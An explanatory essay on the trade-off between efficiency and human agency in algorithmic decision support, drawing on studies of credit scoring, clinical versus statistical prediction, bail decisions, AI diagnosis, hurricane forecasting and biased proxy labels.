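# Efficiency and human agency in algorithmic decision support: the arguments and the evidence

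## What is gained and what is given up when a machine advises on a decision?

Algorithmic decision support gives a person a computed prediction or recommendation about a case, while that person keeps the formal power to decide it. Hospitals run software that warns clinicians when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some judges see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend if released, and lenders and recruiters have similar tools. The ambition predates present-day AI. Meyer (2024) recalls in *Doing AI* that in the 1960s many people expected operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, to give management decisions a scientific basis and perhaps to replace the managers. By the 1980s practitioners had lost much of their interest in it.

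Supporters of algorithmic advice expect it to make decisions faster, cheaper, more consistent and more accurate. Critics worry that it will reduce human agency, meaning people's real power to decide, which requires authority, skill and the chance to act on one's own reasons. They are concerned for both the decision-maker (the professional or official who receives the advice) and the decision subject (the patient, defendant or applicant the decision is about).

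### A loan committee sees a score

In 2010 BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to very small businesses, commissioned a credit-scoring model. Its borrowers have no audited accounts, so a loan officer may estimate a restaurant's earnings by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the average price of a meal. The officer then takes the file to a committee with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If the committee cannot settle a case, it refers the file to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, both of which are expensive.

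Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested a credit-scoring model in eight branches of a bank over four months. For each of about 1,400 applications, a research assistant drew a random number to determine whether the loan committee would see the score, an estimate of the applicant's chance of falling behind on payments. The committee made the decision either way. Committees left 11% of files undecided without the score. When they had it, that share fell by 42%, referrals to the regional manager fell by 48%, and members spent 16% longer on each file. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar ones in the same bank and estimated that the share of loans going bad fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 9.5%. The evidence for that drop is weak (significant only at the 10% level), and the comparison of files with and without the score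 showed no clear change in bad loans.

Oddly, the score contained no new information, since the model worked from the file that the officer had already compiled. In one arm of the trial, committees had to record a provisional decision before seeing the score, knowing that it would appear a moment later. About three quarters of the extra decisions came at that provisional stage. So the score worked mostly by changing how people did their job. Concern for reputation may explain this, though Paravisini and Schoar could not identify the mechanism. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had made the general point long before, writing in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

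### From information to delegation

BancaMia's score sits near one end of a scale of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level version in 1978. SKYbrary, an online library on aviation safety, publishes a similar list, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and reports to the human only on request. Four levels are enough to describe the choices for a loan office.

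| Arrangement | What the machine does with an application | What the decision-maker does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain information | Estimates the risk of non-payment | Weighs the estimate with everything else and decides |
| Recommendation | Proposes one answer, such as a smaller loan | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Default | Prepares an answer that takes effect unless someone objects in time | Steps in or lets it pass |
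| Delegation | Approves or refuses the loan | Sees the case afterwards, if at all |

An override is a decision that goes against the machine's recommendation. A system is said to have a human in the loop when someone must approve, or can change, each output. An organisation can also combine these arrangements by letting the machine decide the cases where its confidence is high and sending the rest to people. This is called selective automation.

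Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied delegation in lending, using 140,000 car-loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or machine underwriters. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower rate of non-payment. According to the paper's later journal version, the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on risky and complicated ones, where the humans' performance declined.

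Parasuraman and colleagues split any task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), and a machine can take over any of them separately. A single scale from information to delegation doesn't show which stages the machine has taken over. At BancaMia, a person gathered the information, the machine did part of the analysis, and people did the rest. The users studied in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) similarly made separate judgements about how much work an AI system should do, how closely they themselves should stay involved, and who should have authority over consequential choices.

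An office can also move down the table without changing its rules. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how this happens in companies. Once a system routinely delivers proposals that fit a busy manager's schedule and come with a plausible justification, decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement", even though the manager still formally makes the decision.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much people leave to AI when nobody sets the rule for them. In the study, a language model sorted 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026 on a five-level scale of human agency. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the human left most or all of the work to the AI in 18%. For making slide decks, the share left mostly or entirely to the AI rose to 59%. The sample excludes Claude Code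 and Claude Cowork, to which people hand whole tasks, so people probably delegate this much in a higher share of all use.

### The parts of efficiency

"Efficiency" covers speed, cost, consistency and accuracy, and a system can improve one while worsening another.

Speed is the easiest effect to measure, in cases per hour or minutes per case. Meyer notes that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes for one. BancaMia's committees of three or four people took 4.7 minutes per file without the score, or about thirteen files an hour, but were slower with it. The bank probably still saved money, because the committees now passed far fewer files up to regional managers, whose base wage was four to eight times a loan officer's. A full account of cost would also include building, checking and maintaining the system, but researchers seldom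 calculate those costs. Meyer cites a review that found 1,836 papers on computerised decision support in hospitals, only nine of which covered the cost of putting a system in place.

Consistency is the absence of noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same or similar cases. Researchers measure noise by giving one file to several officers, or to the same officer twice some weeks apart, and checking how much the answers vary. A fixed formula has no noise of this kind because it always returns the same number for the same inputs, though it can still be wrong every time.

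Measuring the accuracy of a judgement requires an outcome to compare it with. For loans the outcome is repayment, and BancaMia counted a loan as bad if a payment was more than 30 days late six or twelve months after issue. But a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so nobody can tell whether the refusal was a mistake. This was a small problem at BancaMia, whose committees refused almost no one who reached them, but it is a serious one for a court that detains a third of its defendants. Some judgements, such as whether a sentence is just, cannot be checked against any later outcome.

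### The parts of agency

Authority looks like the simplest part, since a rule normally states who decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, showed why the rule is a poor guide. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. In their model a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal but has to spend effort to learn enough to do so. With probability $E$ the superior is informed and picks the best option, worth $B$. Otherwise the superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, if the subordinate (informed with probability $e$) has something to propose. That proposal is worth only $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the two parties' aims agree. Before subtracting the cost of becoming informed, the superior can expect

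$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

Aghion and Tirole modelled human subordinates, but their arithmetic also applies to a machine adviser. Suppose a manager has time to examine one file in five properly ($E = 0.2$), the machine always has a proposal ($e = 1$), and its objective matches the bank's fairly well ($\alpha = 0.9$). The machine then has real authority over 80% of the files and formal authority over none, and the bank still gets 92% of the best possible result. Rubber-stamping is sensible for this manager, so urging managers to "stay in charge" may achieve little when caseloads are heavy.

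Skill includes knowing how to judge a loan, but Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, also stress the ability to tell when one's own judgement or tool is going wrong. A broken shovel looks broken, and radiographers learn the known failures of an MRI scanner. Most AI systems give no such warning, so their users fall back on a general impression of how reliable the system is. Some then give its advice more weight than it deserves (automation bias), and others give it less (here called automation neglect). People who are competent at the underlying task can make either error.

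Agency can also mean acting on one's own reasons. A loan officer may know facts about a case that the machine has no access to, such as that a rival restaurant across the street is about to close. The officer has agency in this sense only if such facts can change the decision. Paravisini and Schoar worried that committee members would instead follow the score because it would justify their decision if the loan went bad, but found no sign of this. Buijsman and colleagues warn that, after long use, people may gradually come to value whatever the system is built to measure without ever having decided to. This would be hard to detect from outside because they would sincerely agree with the machine.

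### Whose agency

Authority moved from BancaMia's regional managers to its committees. Little changed for applicants, except that fewer had to wait for a second round. They had no more say than before, and the bank made about as many loans.

Agency has at least three possible holders, and the interests of the decision-maker and the decision subject often conflict. A judge's discretion is power over a defendant. When loan officers decided at their own discretion in face-to-face meetings, many people suspected that this allowed bias against minorities and women. Paravisini and Schoar mention that a visible score may deter committee members from overstating the creditworthiness of friends and relatives, a milder version of the problem. Those members lose some freedom, but applicants without friends on the committee benefit. However, if an officer no longer has the power to act on an applicant's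 explanation, the applicant loses something too.

Not everyone involved necessarily benefits from efficiency gains. Jansen and colleagues report that in the car-loan experiment, the machine's loans had higher interest rates as well as less non-payment. The lender's extra profit therefore came partly from the higher interest that borrowers paid.

Society also has to keep enough knowledge to check the systems it depends on and to change or withdraw them. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) gives the example of policing platforms that decide by themselves where patrols go, and argues that dividing influence between people and machines in this way makes it harder to hold anyone accountable by the usual means. A city could be satisfied with its patrol software for years, then find when it wants to replace it that no officer remembers how to plan patrols. This could happen even if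 every decision-maker acted reasonably, and economists have modelled how sensible individual reliance might deplete shared knowledge.

### Exchange, complement or loan

People who argue about decision support tend to picture the choice in one of three ways.

Many treat machine advice as a fixed exchange, in which more efficiency means less agency. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) defines algorithmic decision-making as transferring control to the machine "in exchange for optimal outcomes", then measures how much people mind the transfer. The best support for this view would come from an experiment that keeps the machine the same and varies only the human's control, as *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) does. In groups of three, 243 people played a bargaining game, trading coloured chips with help from one AI model in three forms: an Advisor that proposed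 trades, a Coach that commented on the player's own proposals, and a Delegate that traded for the player. More people preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), yet only access to the Delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. The AI's proposals were better than the humans' in every form, but players with an Advisor or a Coach edited, overrode or ignored them.

That looks like a trade-off between efficiency and agency, at least in a game where the AI outplayed people and the experimenters had set the value of every chip, so players had little knowledge of their own to contribute. But one clear case of both rising together would show that gaining one doesn't always mean giving up the other. BancaMia comes close to being such a case for the committee members, though not for the managers above them.

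Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good design can deliver both efficiency and human agency. He says that a single scale running from human control to automation made designers think they had to choose between the two, and he proposes measuring each on its own axis. A surgical robot scores high on both because it automates a great deal and lets the surgeon cut more precisely. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of excessive automation. Its designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch it off.

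Tests of this view need to distinguish augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that a person with machine advice does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the pair does better than either alone. If a committee judges 70% of loans correctly, the machine 80%, and the committee with the machine's advice 75%, there is augmentation without synergy, and a bank that cared only about accuracy would use the machine alone. Synergy is therefore stronger evidence for complementarity, provided that people also keep effective power to change the result. Meyer regards the absence of synergy as a fairly consistent finding in research on aided decisions. One failed design is weak evidence against a claim about what good design can do, but repeated failure across careful designs would count heavily, and without some such standard the claim would be too hard to refute.

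Others argue that the gains come now and the loss of skill comes later. The classic source is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), on process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of the day, which were therefore "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. Operators take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual, but by then they are out of practice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with thirty people on a simulated control task, found a similar problem in the short run. Automating the execution of actions helped most while everything ran normally, but when the automation failed, people who had no longer been carrying out those actions themselves recovered less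 well.

Deskilling is a fall in unaided ability after a period of relying on a machine. Detecting it requires testing people without the machine, before and after that period, and comparing them with a group that never had it. The trial also has to be long enough, since one of a few months can record the gains and miss a later loss of skill. Newcomers need separate tests, because someone who trained with the machine from the start may have no earlier skill to lose. Unaided ability that held steady or improved would be evidence against deskilling, and there is a little from BancaMia. By the third month, committees were settling files without a score as often as files with one, apparently because they had learned from the scored files how to judge the rest. But this result measures how readily the committees decided rather than how well, and it covers only four months.

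A real loss of skill may also not matter much. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who can no longer write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant than before. The loss matters only if someone has to work without the machine or judge whether it is right.

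## Are machines' judgements faster, more consistent and more accurate than people's?

BancaMia's committees made the final decision on every loan, so that trial can't show how well the score would have done by itself. By then, psychologists had been comparing formulas directly with experts for decades. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, collected the early results in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person judges a case after looking over the facts. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule turns the facts into an answer.

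In one study that Meehl reviewed, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading a file of test scores and personal details. A formula that used only the student's school record and one aptitude test did about as well or better. Meehl found about twenty such studies, and in all but one the statistical method at least matched the experts.

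Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise* (2021) that the formula was more accurate in 63 of these studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. Even when it was no more accurate, the formula was faster and cheaper, and in many of the studies the experts had information that it lacked. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when they had interview material.

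Comparisons between people and formulas test how well each combines facts, but someone has to collect those facts first, and people are often good at that. A formula can add up a test score and a school record almost instantly, but a loan officer assessing a restaurant still has to visit and count how many tables are full at lunch.

### Why a crude formula can beat the person it imitates

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, studied how crude a formula could be and still predict better than people. A linear rule multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are usually fitted to past outcomes, but in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reported on rules whose weights were chosen in other ways. Some rules imitated a person, with weights fitted to that person's past judgements. Others had random weights, with only the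 direction fixed, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The simplest gave every fact equal weight. The table shows how closely each set of predictions followed the real outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Task | People | Formula imitating each person | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychotic from neurotic patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
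| Predicting graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting staff ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The second column of numbers is the strange one. The imitating formula has no information about outcomes at all, only about what the person said, and yet it beats the person. To see how, split the person's judgement into the part that a linear rule can reproduce and a remainder. Let $R$ be the correlation between the rule and the person, $r_M$ the correlation between the rule and the outcome, and $r_\varepsilon$ the correlation between the remainder and the outcome. The person's own correlation with the outcome is then

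$$r_J = R\,r_M + \sqrt{1-R^2}\;r_\varepsilon.$$

If the remainder is pure noise (tiredness, mood, whichever file came before), $r_\varepsilon$ is zero and the person scores $R\,r_M$, below the rule's $r_M$. With $R = 0.8$ and $r_M = 0.5$, the person gets 0.4. To match the rule, the person's departures from it would have to correlate with the outcome at about 0.17. This is possible because people sometimes notice a fact outside the file or an informative combination of facts that a linear rule can't express. In Dawes's examples, what people noticed in this way improved their accuracy by less than the noise reduced it.

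Rules that weighted the facts equally did even better, which suggests that people also weighed the facts badly. But a person had to choose the facts and decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, so these rules rely on a good deal of human expertise.

How much noise do professionals produce? Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that gave the same files to several of its underwriters, the employees who set premiums. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, which is the gap between a premium of $9,500 and one of $16,700. It's tempting to think that such differences cancel out over many customers. They don't, since the company loses business on the premiums that are too high and loses money on the ones that are too low. For judgements that have a right answer, the average squared error is

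$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2,$$

where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter around it. For a fixed formula only the bias term remains. If underwriters are right on average but have a noise of 10 (in whatever unit), a formula that is always 8 too high beats them, 64 to 100, and one that is always 12 too high loses.

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Its users can measure this noise in the way the insurance company did.

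### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

The Oregon result is incomplete because the university could collect ratings only for students it had admitted, so nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem on a far larger scale in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court.

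Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 554,689 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released about 74% of the defendants, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model, which adds together the results of many small decision trees, on each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, then tested it on cases not used in training. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

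In a simulation, jailing people in the model's order of risk cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missed dates here, so accounts that report a 24.7% fall in crime can mislead. The paper also found improvements when it measured re-arrests.

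These figures depend on what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them, which nobody can know, just as nobody can know whether refused loan applicants would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision under study determines which outcomes researchers can observe. It could easily make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one is visibly agitated in court and the judge jails only that one. The model rates both as low risk because it uses only the files, and the calm defendant returned to court. If the court had followed the model and released both, the agitated defendant might have failed to return.

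Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing judges who received similar mixes of cases but released different shares of them. In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss a court date, while a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 15 do. The model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, so that both groups have the same number in jail. If seven of those ten were among the 18, only 11 missed dates remain, compared with the stricter judge's 15. Every outcome in this comparison is known because the model only jails people who had been released. In the real data, the model's choices also resulted in fewer missed dates than the stricter judges' choices.

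That is good evidence that judges ranked defendants badly. But it can't show what would happen if courts released people whom even the lenient judges jailed, so the larger estimates of how far jailing could fall depend more on assumptions. The study also simulated courts that followed the model, whereas real judges can override it. Still, Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern as Dawes, in that a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. The extra information judges picked up in the courtroom seems to have misled them on balance.

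### Diagnosis in a simulated clinic

Today's models are far stronger than those in the bail study. In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of one current system, the diagnostic tool MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests that MAI-DxO ordered would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

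*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The diagnostician, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to stop. A language model with the full case file releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. Another model marks the final answer on a five-point scale, where four means treatment would be largely unchanged. In-house physicians who marked a sample of answers mostly agreed with its scores.

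UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the hard cases at about $8,400 a case. Adding MAI-DxO, the panel of simulated doctors, raised accuracy by about four points and saved about $3,000 a case. Most of the lead over the physicians therefore comes from the underlying language model, which any hospital could obtain.

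The simulation leaves out much of medical practice. There is no patient to examine, and the gatekeeper gives a tidy written answer to each question. When someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. The conditions for the human doctors were also artificial. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2025 version used cases chosen for their extreme difficulty and barred its generalists from using search engines or consulting colleagues. Those generalists scored 20%. The physicians in the *Science* version, who had reference materials, scored 36%, so the test conditions may affect the human score considerably. UA.News adds that specialists and medical teams normally handle such cases, and the study tested neither.

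The emergency cases partly address this, because they came from ordinary hospital records and the machine still led by more than 30 points. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* describes another study, published in *Science*, that tested an older OpenAI model, a preview of o1, on real emergency records. The model found the right diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of early emergency cases, against roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to the *Science* news report that Human Progress quotes. That lead is smaller, though the model was older and the scoring different, and this test also used only written notes. On the evidence so far, a good language model diagnoses from a written record better than a generalist working alone. Nobody has yet measured how much of that lead would remain if the model had to get the information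 from a frightened patient. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan to run the system alongside standard care for patients who consent, which should begin to provide that evidence.

### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricane forecasting avoids most of these difficulties. The forecasts are real, and the storm's path doesn't depend on what anyone predicted, so every forecast gets a score and there are no selective labels. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storm tracks better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% at five days. It had also done better at most lead times the year before. It predicted storm strength only about as well as the official forecasts,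 and a program that blends and corrects several models predicted strength best.

Most of the storms in that sample were probably in the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a quiet Atlantic and a busy Pacific under a very strong El Niño, and the first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, did not form until October. Conventional models at first predicted that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore, as KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) recounts.

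However, the center's forecasters have used AI models in making the official forecast since June 2025, and in 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the blends they consult, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). They followed DeepMind's model closely for Isaias. The 2026 scores therefore compare the model with experts who could see its forecast along with everything else, and those experts still predicted storm tracks less accurately. Unaided forecasters would presumably have done even worse.

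But the experts were less accurate partly by choice. Lowry explains that a model's forecast can change sharply with each run, every six or twelve hours, while officials planning an evacuation need a stable forecast. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than its rivals, but its forecasts initially shifted far more than the official one. Scoring forecasts by track error alone penalizes this caution. Comparisons in other fields may have the same problem, since a judge or a doctor may be pursuing a goal that the researchers didn't measure.

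Supporters of the machine can reply that once people state such an aim, programmers can build it in. Steadiness is easy to measure, and smoothing a model's output from run to run is not hard. The problem may also vary from storm to storm. The center's director, Michael Brennan, told CNN that AI models had been the more consistent ones for Isaias, in a report that KSL carried as *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a version of this worry on bail, where judges might have looked bad at predicting missed court dates because they cared more about violent crime or racial fairness. The researchers found that the model could reduce every category of crime they examined while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. The supporters' reply works well for aims that people can put into words and agree on, but it is weaker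 where people discover what they care about only when a case comes up.

### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

A model can also be very accurate at predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes one such case, an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra help with complicated health problems. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more.

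The algorithm used predicted cost to decide which patients needed extra care. Sicker patients generally cost more, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the extra-care programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this difference in health at the same score would raise the share of Black patients among those referred from 17.7% to 46.5%. A check on accuracy alone would have missed this bias, because the cost predictions were about equally good for both groups.

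Here cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one people care about. The remedy is to choose a better label. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained a version on a mixture of health and cost, the excess of illness among Black patients fell by 84%. Another advantage of the algorithm is that the researchers could find the fault, because they had its score for every patient and could compare it with the medical records. A doctor who unconsciously treats past spending as a sign of need leaves no similar record to check.

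A better label isn't always available, however. The hospital had records of chronic illness, but courts have no records of crimes that never led to an arrest. A model trained on arrests may therefore reproduce any unevenness in where the police patrol. This was less of a problem for the New York study's main outcome, because courts record a missed court date wherever the defendant lives.

### The same mistake in every case

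Removing noise has a drawback when the formula is wrong, because the errors then fall on the same people every time. Suppose that three banks each refuse one good applicant in ten by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in a thousand gets three refusals, and the rest can find a loan somewhere. If all three banks use the same model, one in ten gets three refusals, even though the banks are no less accurate than before.

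Human errors aren't independent either. Loan officers who share a prejudice will turn away the same applicants, and no one can correct them all at once, as developers sometimes can with a machine. According to Lowry, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths well but predicted their strength less accurately than a guess from historical averages. It underestimated strength so regularly that its developers could write a simple correction, which cut the error to a third of its size when they tried it on the 2025 storms. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center also protect themselves by consulting several models built in different ways.

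The correction was possible because a hurricane's actual strength is known within days. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, and if its competitors use the same model, no other lender will make a loan that could show the refusal was a mistake.

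## Why keep a decision in human hands if the machine is more accurate?

Paul Meehl, who collected the early evidence that formulas predict better than experts, also gave the best-known example of a case where nobody should follow the formula. In it, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table (a record of past frequencies) gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But Glotz has just broken his leg, which the table doesn't account for. It still gives 90%, while anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero.

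Some arguments for human control, like this one, are that it leads to better results. Others are that it matters even if the results are somewhat worse.

### Facts that the model doesn't have

According to the broken-leg argument, people should be able to override the machine because they can notice relevant facts that lie outside a model's data, and because acting on those facts improves decisions. For example, a loan officer reviewing a restaurant's application might know that a rival restaurant is about to close.

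Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things, but people also see broken legs that aren't there. For a yes-or-no prediction, overriding the machine raises accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A clinician correctly overrides it in all 10 cases with a real broken leg, but also overrides it in 30 cases that merely seem unusual, where the model is still right 90% of the time. Those 30 overrides fix 3 wrong answers but introduce 27 new errors, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88.6%.

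Meehl's solution was to keep score. When a clinician insists that a case is different, someone should look up how often that clinician has been right when saying so. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows that scoring of this sort favours the formula almost by definition. Take all the cases with the same recorded facts $x$, and let $q_x$ be the share of them in which the event happened. If everyone in the group gets the same prediction $p$, and the score is the squared error, the group's average error is

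$$q_x(1-p)^2 + (1-q_x)\,p^2,$$

which is smallest when $p = q_x$. The best prediction is therefore the group's own frequency. Nobody who uses only the recorded facts can beat a good table of frequencies, as long as the future resembles the past. To do better, a person needs a fact that the table lacks.

Recht calls the contest rigged because Meehl limited it to questions with a few possible answers and to facts that a machine could read. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. But machines can now read far more than in 1986, when Meehl noted that character recognition barely worked. A language model that reads the nurse's notes will find the broken leg if the nurse wrote it down. People keep an advantage where they learn things that nobody records, though in the New York bail study, what judges picked up in the courtroom seems to have misled them.

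### A changed world and a wrong goal

A model's rules come from past cases, but the people it assesses may change. The argument for a human check is that a person can notice the change before it shows up in the model's results. Recht reports that medical risk assessments can go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within a few years.

However, a clinician's experience comes from the past too. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made this point in 1952 against doctors who objected to statistics because every patient is unique. If that were a good objection, he replied, doctors couldn't learn from their earlier patients either. Developers can also retrain a stale model, as technology companies constantly do. People still have to decide when to distrust the model between updates, which is hard. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems become less reliable on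 cases unlike their training data, but that users often can't tell which cases those are. The system's confidence score is a poor guide, because a tiny change to the input can produce a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

People can also notice when a machine has been given the wrong goal, as with the American hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs when the hospitals cared about their health. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a general pattern in which need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score, and opportunity becomes an eligibility threshold. Each of these translations requires someone to make a choice about values.

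This is a good argument for human control of the goal, but a weaker one for having a person decide every case. The fault in the hospital algorithm showed up across many patients, and a doctor who saw them one at a time would probably have missed it. A doctor who did object could have helped only that patient, whereas a better label changed everyone's scores. Case-by-case discretion is more useful when the official measure leaves out benefits that show up only in individual lives. Recht thinks that family doctors and trial judges often take them into account.

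### Acting on one's own reasons

Autonomy, in the usual philosophical sense, is the ability to decide and act according to one's own values. It requires competence, which includes memory, planning and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the person's values don't result from distortion or illegitimate influence. Buijsman and colleagues apply both conditions to what they call domain-specific autonomy, which is self-government within one area of skill. A radiologist could lose autonomy in reading scans without losing it in the rest of life.

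From this one can build an argument that doesn't depend on the machine's mistakes:

1. It is valuable in itself for people to act on reasons that they understand and endorse.
2. Someone who follows a recommendation without access to the reasons for it is not acting in this way.
3. So following the machine has a cost, even when the machine is right.

One objection is that people routinely rely on expertise they don't understand. A patient may not know how an antibiotic works but still has a good reason to take it, because the doctor knows about infections and the patient wants to get well. Deciding whom to trust is itself a decision, and delegating one task can leave a person freer to pursue larger aims. Buijsman and colleagues accept much of this. They object far less to people losing the ability to do mental arithmetic than to people losing control over their decisions and values.

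But the objection assumes that the person chose to delegate. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a major change, which means facing it as one's own choice, and drifting into it through inertia or procedure. People who drift may still like the result, because the distinction concerns only how they got there. A doctor opts if she tests a diagnostic tool on old cases, decides to rely on it for skin rashes and keeps checking its record. She drifts if her hospital installs the tool and she stops disagreeing with it after a few months. Only in the first case does she exercise much autonomy in relying on the tool.

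It also matters whose life the decision concerns. A patient choosing between risky surgery and a slower decline is deciding how to live, and an accurate survival estimate doesn't settle that. Ji, drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul, adds that some choices change what the chooser values, so that no forecast can tell the person beforehand what the new life will be worth to them. A judge setting bail is in a different position. The judge may find it satisfying to exercise judgement, but that is a poor reason to jail someone whom the model would rightly have released. So the argument from autonomy is strong for people deciding about themselves and weak for professionals deciding about others. (How much accuracy people will actually give up to keep control is a matter for experiments.)

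### A hearing and an explanation

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to judging individuals by group frequencies. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. This argument faces Hill's objection when applied to prediction, but it has more force when applied to how people should be treated. A decision that seriously affects someone should be open to reasons that person can offer. A model with fixed inputs can't respond to a reason that none of its inputs records, so someone who can respond should make the decision, or at least be able to change it. Ji makes a related criticism that the debate about human oversight tends to focus on whether the judge or doctor exercises sound judgement and to neglect whether the person judged has any opportunity to question the result.

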